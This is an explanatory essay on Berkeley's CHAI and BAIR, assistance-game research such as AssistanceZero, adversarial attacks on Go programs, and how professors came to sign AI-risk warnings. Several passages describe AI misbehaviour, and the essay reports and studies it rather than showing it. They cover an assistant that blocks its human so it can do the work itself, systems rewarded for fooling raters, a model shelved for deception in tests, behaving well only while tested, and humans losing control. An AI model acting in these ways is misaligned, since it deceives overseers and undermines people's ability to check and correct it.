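Gleave, Dennis, Levine and Russell then joined Tony Wang and others to attack Go programs that play better than any human, and they won. This addressed a possible objection to the earlier work, that its research robots were fragile and a stronger system would be harder to fool. Russell wrote in 2023 that the Go programs lost to a silly strategy that no human would fall for. Programs that were superhuman against normal opponents could still lose to a determined attacker, even in a game that researchers had studied for decades.

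### Assistance games in Minecraft

Earlier studies of assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, such as which fruit or gem to collect. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Russell and Dragan were co-authors, and an Open Philanthropy grant to CHAI partly funded the work.

In their game, a person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks, and an AI assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct block that either of them places or removes earns a point, and each mistake loses one. With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to do almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but the authors warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the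 person from building so that it could do the work itself.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible future moves. Such a search requires knowing the reward and what happens next, and here both depend on the hidden plan. The team therefore trained a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and the search uses those predictions. To model the person, they recorded five people over 18 building sessions and combined imitation of their play with some planning.

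Working with a simulated person, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. A second assistant had learned by imitating an expert helper, much as chatbots first learn by imitating good answers. It built about 3% of the house and saved the person almost no actions.

The team then had real people build the same house alone and with each of three helpers: the rival assistant, AssistanceZero and Carroll, the human expert. On a five-point scale, people rated the rival's helpfulness 1.7, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and Carroll's 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the excess.

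This is good evidence that assistance games can work with complicated goals, but weaker evidence that they are better than the methods behind commercial AI. The rival assistant was trained to imitate only nine sessions of expert help, and the team didn't test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a system learns to give answers that people rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues argued that this method rewards systems for fooling the people who rate them. They sketched an alternative, left for future work, in which one language model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges whether the assistant completed it. The study also didn't test whether the assistant would accept being switched off, the problem that first interested safety researchers in assistance games.

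Russell still thought the usual approach was wrong in October 2026, when OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because it was deceptive in tests. "I think it's about time," he said, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. In the same interview, according to the Ukrainian news report *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (InternetUA, 2026), Russell said he had first used the term "alignment" for AI's goals in 2014. He now regretted it because it made people think the solution was a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he called unattainable. He also wanted governments to certify AI models before release, as they do passenger aircraft.

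His position had shifted somewhat since 2016, when he and his co-authors ended their first paper on assistance games by hoping for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose". But the change fits the off-switch game, in which a machine can be safe without perfect information about people's wishes. It still needs the right degree of uncertainty about those wishes, and the Berkeley papers had not solved how to set it.

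## How did attitudes toward safety research in BAIR change?

By 2024, six of Berkeley's computer science professors had signed a public warning that AI could lead to human extinction. Ten years earlier, Russell seems to have been the only one speaking out. It is much harder to tell what the rest of BAIR thought, because there seems to be no public survey of the lab's members. The closest is a 2021 survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, of whom 44 replied. *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, a post about the results, lists "CHAI or UC Berkeley" as a single category. Everyone surveyed already worked on the problem, so the results can't show what a typical BAIR student in computer vision thought.

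That leaves personal accounts, public statements and people's choice of work, all of which can mislead. People who took up safety research are more likely to have told their story than people who ignored it, and signing a statement requires little commitment from a professor. Changing research topic requires more, but sometimes a grant pays for it.

Dragan also took roughly the position that unreliable AI is worrying even if it isn't expected to threaten humanity's survival. In an undated Future of Life Institute profile from her time as an associate professor, she was "highly skeptical" that current progress would soon lead to general AI, but she thought that even narrow AI tools could have side effects that were catastrophic for society. In another profile, from her years as an assistant professor, she said only that she disliked that her work could have unintended side effects and be misused.

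*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a Responsible AI UK report on a survey of the wider field, found that only 3% of researchers were most worried about existential risk, which did not make the top ten concerns. The figure leaves out people who take extinction seriously but worry more about something else. Still, it is a reason not to treat six professors who signed warnings as typical of their colleagues.

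### Before CHAI opened

In April 2014 Russell published an article about the dangers of advanced AI with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. They wrote that AI's impact depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether it can be controlled at all. *Diary of a Doomer*, a personal history of arguments over AI risk, calls the article the first loud attempt to warn the public.

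Hadfield-Menell was then finishing the first year of his doctorate and working on robots. He recalled in a 2018 episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, that his adviser, evidently Russell, came back from a sabbatical talking about value alignment and existential risk. Hadfield-Menell made the subject his main research topic about a year later, so Russell had won over one of CHAI's most important students before the center existed.

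Hadfield-Menell described the older attitude as an oversight, not hostility. The field usually models decisions over time as Markov decision processes, in which the reward is specified from outside the model, so the mathematics doesn't address whether it is the right reward. Hadfield-Menell thought this assumption had been fine for making progress but had "put blinders on the field".

Dragan similarly said she hadn't worried much about robots' goals while robots barely worked. By January 2017 she was taking part in Beneficial AI, a conference Russell co-chaired. She told Conn (2017), in *Anca Dragan Interview*, that she liked its variety of topics, which included jobs and policy as well as superintelligence.

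Neither of them described colleagues mocking the subject or getting in its way, though Open Philanthropy's hope in 2016 that CHAI would secure a place for safety research in mainstream AI suggests that its place was not yet secure. But these accounts all come from people who were already interested in the subject. A professor who heard about existential risk in 2015 and was indifferent would have had no reason to record it.

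### CHAI's campaign for acceptance

CHAI said openly that it wanted to change its colleagues' minds. In 2020 Russell listed "legitimacy building" among the center's goals. The plan was that CHAI's researchers would say in papers and talks that they wanted to reduce large-scale risks, which would make it easier for others to do the same. They sent most of their papers to the most selective mainstream conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML in machine learning. One aim of Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, was to start "converting the AI community to a new way of thinking". He also discussed the risks of fixed objectives, and CHAI's alternative, in the 2020 edition of his textbook, which he said almost 1,500 universities used.

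Russell believed the conference papers had helped make AI safety a respectable field. They probably did, since reviewers at competitive conferences accepted them. But a reviewer could admire a proof about assistance games, or an experiment with Overcooked, without accepting any claim about extinction. The endorsements Russell quoted for his book came from outside Berkeley. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, said it had made him a convert, and the other endorsers worked at universities in Montreal, Beijing and Princeton or in industry.

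Russell also reported that BAIR's admissions committee had seen a growing number of applicants mention CHAI in their statements, but he gave no figures, and several of CHAI's own investigators sat on the committee. In fall 2020, a record six new doctoral students joined CHAI to study with him and Dragan. Even a strong rise in interest among applicants would show that CHAI was attracting newcomers, but not that it was persuading people already in the lab.

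Attendance at CHAI's annual workshop rose from 30 in 2017 to 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, when the pandemic moved it online. CHAI planned to bring together about 250 people for the June 2026 workshop, according to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). A little over half of the 2020 participants reported making significant changes to their work as a result of attending, but CHAI had chosen participants from the recommendations of earlier ones, and most already had a strong interest in reducing existential risk. Participants also came from many institutions, so these numbers are a better measure of the field's growth than of opinion in BAIR.

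The admissions, conference and workshop claims all come from CHAI. Brian Christian, a writer close to the center who had attended its seminars since 2017, was just as positive. He wrote in *The Alignment Problem* (2020) that alignment had become one of computer science's "most central and most urgent" questions, as quoted in the study guide SuperSummary.

Two other Berkeley researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student, took a different approach and worked with researchers from Google and OpenAI on a guide to open problems. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided the subject into making systems withstand hazards, spotting hazards, steering systems, and reducing the dangers of deploying them. Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter that they had written it for machine learning researchers in general. He wanted over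 a third of those researchers to work on safety, and he said the discussion couldn't stay within the small community of effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good.

Hendrycks and Steinhardt offered BAIR's members problems they could start on with the methods they already used, which was less demanding than Russell's call for new foundations.

### What Berkeley's professors signed

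In 2023 Russell called the November 2022 release of ChatGPT "a turning point" that had moved AI's promise and dangers beyond hypothetical debate. He said CHAI had discussed policy as a hypothetical for years, and that policy was now becoming real.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks ran by then, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its introduction said that people could still find it difficult to voice such concerns, and that the statement was meant to show how many experts shared them.

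Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) issued the other, longer warning, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They argued that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and that this could lead to human extinction. They released the paper in October 2023, and the journal *Science* published it the following May. Five of the 25 authors were Berkeley professors.

| Professor | Signed the 2023 statement | Co-wrote the *Science* paper | Position at CHAI |
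|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Yes | Yes | Director |
| Anca Dragan | Yes | Yes | Faculty |
| Dawn Song | Yes | Yes | Affiliate |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Yes | No | Affiliate |
| Pieter Abbeel | Not found | Yes | Faculty |
| Trevor Darrell | Not found | Yes | None listed |

Darrell's co-authorship is the most revealing because he had no listed position at CHAI. He and Abbeel, who also co-wrote the paper, were both leaders of BAIR. A University of Oxford press release about the paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, presented Abbeel, Dragan, Song and Darrell as leading figures in their own subfields and mentioned the safety researchers separately.

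The paper also asked for much more than the one-sentence statement did. Bengio and colleagues estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety, and called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted developers to be required to show that their plans kept risks within acceptable limits, and governments to be ready to halt development if a system's abilities became too worrying. A co-author need not agree with every line, but a professor who thought the danger was fanciful would have had good reason not to join the paper.

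Song and Russell also joined scientists from China in calling for international controls. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Song as a signatory of statements from meetings in Oxford, Beijing and Venice. Russell and the other signatories of the statement in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* likewise asked developers to spend a third of their research money on safety.

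Missing signatures are harder to interpret, because people may miss the email, dislike petitions or object to the wording. The names of Levine, Gopnik, Goldberg, Jitendra Malik and Benjamin Recht, a Berkeley machine learning researcher, don't appear among the several hundred that the Center for AI Safety displays before a "Show More" button. Gopnik and Goldberg are CHAI affiliates. Of CHAI's eight founding investigators, including Russell, only four appear. Abbeel and Darrell are also missing, but they put their names to a much more detailed warning a few months later.

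Concern about AI did not necessarily change what people worked on. Dragan moved into safety work at Google DeepMind, but Abbeel went on to lead the development of more capable models at Amazon.

### The arguments against

Michael I. Jordan, a Berkeley professor of computer science and statistics and a pioneer of machine learning, rejects much of this thinking about AI. In an interview summarized in *Expert* (2023), published by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, he dismissed the idea of smart machines killing all humans as science fiction. He called language models a powerful tool with big limitations and wanted more work on systems that could handle uncertainty and "what if" questions.

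He later expressed concern about the AI industry. At a conference in Paris in February 2025, according to the business school HEC Paris, he called it "nonsense" to think that companies could take humanity's knowledge for free, build a super-intelligent system and save the world with it. He also said the race to build the biggest language model was not feasible and "is going to ruin us".

Jordan also thinks AI companies misunderstand intelligence. The podcast Thriving on Overload (2025) summarized his themes as the social and cultural roots of human genius and the reasons AI is not true superintelligence. He returned to the subject in May 2026 on Machine Learning Street Talk. *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* also explained that he had never thought of himself as an AI researcher. On this view, safety depends on the whole system of people, markets and machines, so studying the goals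 of a single machine misses most of the problem.

Bengio and his coauthors, including four of Jordan's EECS colleagues besides Russell, had an answer to the charge of science fiction, though they didn't name Jordan. Their scenario starts with a system whose reward is misspecified, and it doesn't require a machine that hates people. Companies, governments and armies let the system make more and more decisions, because human checking is slow and expensive and their rivals are cutting back on it. These institutions may eventually be unable to take back control.

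This doesn't answer Jordan's doubts about whether such capable systems are coming. On that question, the paper pointed out that AI had already surpassed people at strategy games and at predicting how proteins fold, and argued that there was no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human level. It also argued that preparing too late would do far more harm than preparing too early. Jordan's 2023 remarks about limitations referred to that year's models. Hendrycks notes in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* that AI went from barely managing arithmetic to a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2024.

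CHAI had also considered dangers that don't depend on a single superintelligent machine. In a 2020 report, Andrew Critch and David Krueger argued that AI could threaten humanity's survival before it reached superintelligence. They identified interactions among many independently built systems as one neglected danger. This is fairly close to Jordan's interest in collective behavior, although he draws a different conclusion.

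Some critics worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Bengio and colleagues replied that it was "not a question of either/or", because current and future harms often have similar causes and solutions. This argument is plausible for research on misspecified rewards, which covers both social media feeds and future autonomous systems, but less convincing for funding and political attention, which are limited.

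CHAI's own members disagreed about the size of the danger. In August 2019, while still a CHAI student, Rohin Shah gave a very rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future. He explained why in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019):

- AI will probably improve gradually, so it will fail in smaller ways first and researchers will fix the causes. He gave the surge of research into unfair algorithms as an example.
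- More powerful systems will probably use concepts closer to human ones, which will make them easier to understand.
- Many arguments for disaster assume that an AI system has a separate goal and a general intelligence that serves it. Shah thought trained systems were more like a mixture of habits that had tended to earn reward.

The last of these was awkward for CHAI because its case against the standard model began with a machine pursuing a fixed objective. Shah cautioned that it mainly weakened existing arguments that AI would be dangerous and did not prove that AI would be safe.

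The argument that AI would improve gradually mattered most to Shah. If AI jumped from below human level to vastly above it within a week, he put the chance of disaster at about 70%, perhaps more. He also doubted that companies or countries would race ahead recklessly, because extinction would be just as bad for them as for everyone else. Bengio and colleagues were less confident on both points. They thought competition could push developers to cut corners, and that an advanced system might behave well during tests but differently afterward, which would hide the early failures Shah was counting on.

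Shah was leading an alignment team at Google DeepMind when he signed the 2023 statement. Signing it was consistent with his estimate of a 10% chance of extinction, which is easily large enough to justify working on the problem.

### Did CHAI change people's minds?

Concern about AI was growing well beyond Berkeley when CHAI opened in 2016. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates the founding of OpenAI and a well-known open letter on AI to 2015. In 2016, Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area, and researchers published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential list of technical questions. Some BAIR members would probably have become interested in safety research even without CHAI.

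The signatures on the extinction statement support this. Among the signatories whom the Center for AI Safety classes as AI scientists, at least nine are professors at the University of Toronto and four are at Berkeley. CHAI had branches at Michigan and Cornell but not at Toronto. The comparison is crude because it doesn't account for the size of each university or the influence of Geoffrey Hinton, Toronto's most famous AI researcher, who signed first. But it shows that a university could have many professors who worried about AI risk without CHAI on campus.

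Funding and progress in AI also had an effect, and these influences are difficult to separate even for one person. Steinhardt and Song advised Hendrycks's doctorate, according to SCAI's *Dr Dan Hendrycks*, and he had fellowships from the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy. Both advisers were sympathetic to safety research, Open Philanthropy was concerned about AI risk, and Hendrycks was also one of CHAI's students. AI was changing quickly too, and in a 2021 paper with Steinhardt, he named new large-scale models as one reason for the work.

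Progress in AI seems to have been the most important cause of the change among established professors. Dragan gave it as a reason both for her early concern and for her later move into industry. The paper that Abbeel and Darrell coauthored opened with the speed of AI's progress and came out less than a year after ChatGPT. By then, CHAI had been making its case to both men for about seven years.

CHAI probably had more influence on students. It gave them courses, advisers and a group of people who took the problem seriously, and several made careers of working on it. But it is hard to tell whether CHAI persuaded students or attracted those who were already concerned. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that the people least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. Learning about the subject may make people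 worry, which would support CHAI's strategy of seminars and mainstream papers. Or people who already worry may be more likely to learn about it, and the rising number of applicants who named CHAI fits that explanation at least as well.

Darrell is the best test case for CHAI's influence on the rest of BAIR, because he helped run the lab but did not join CHAI. He co-wrote the 2023 paper, which shows what he thought by then but not whether CHAI or ChatGPT influenced him more.
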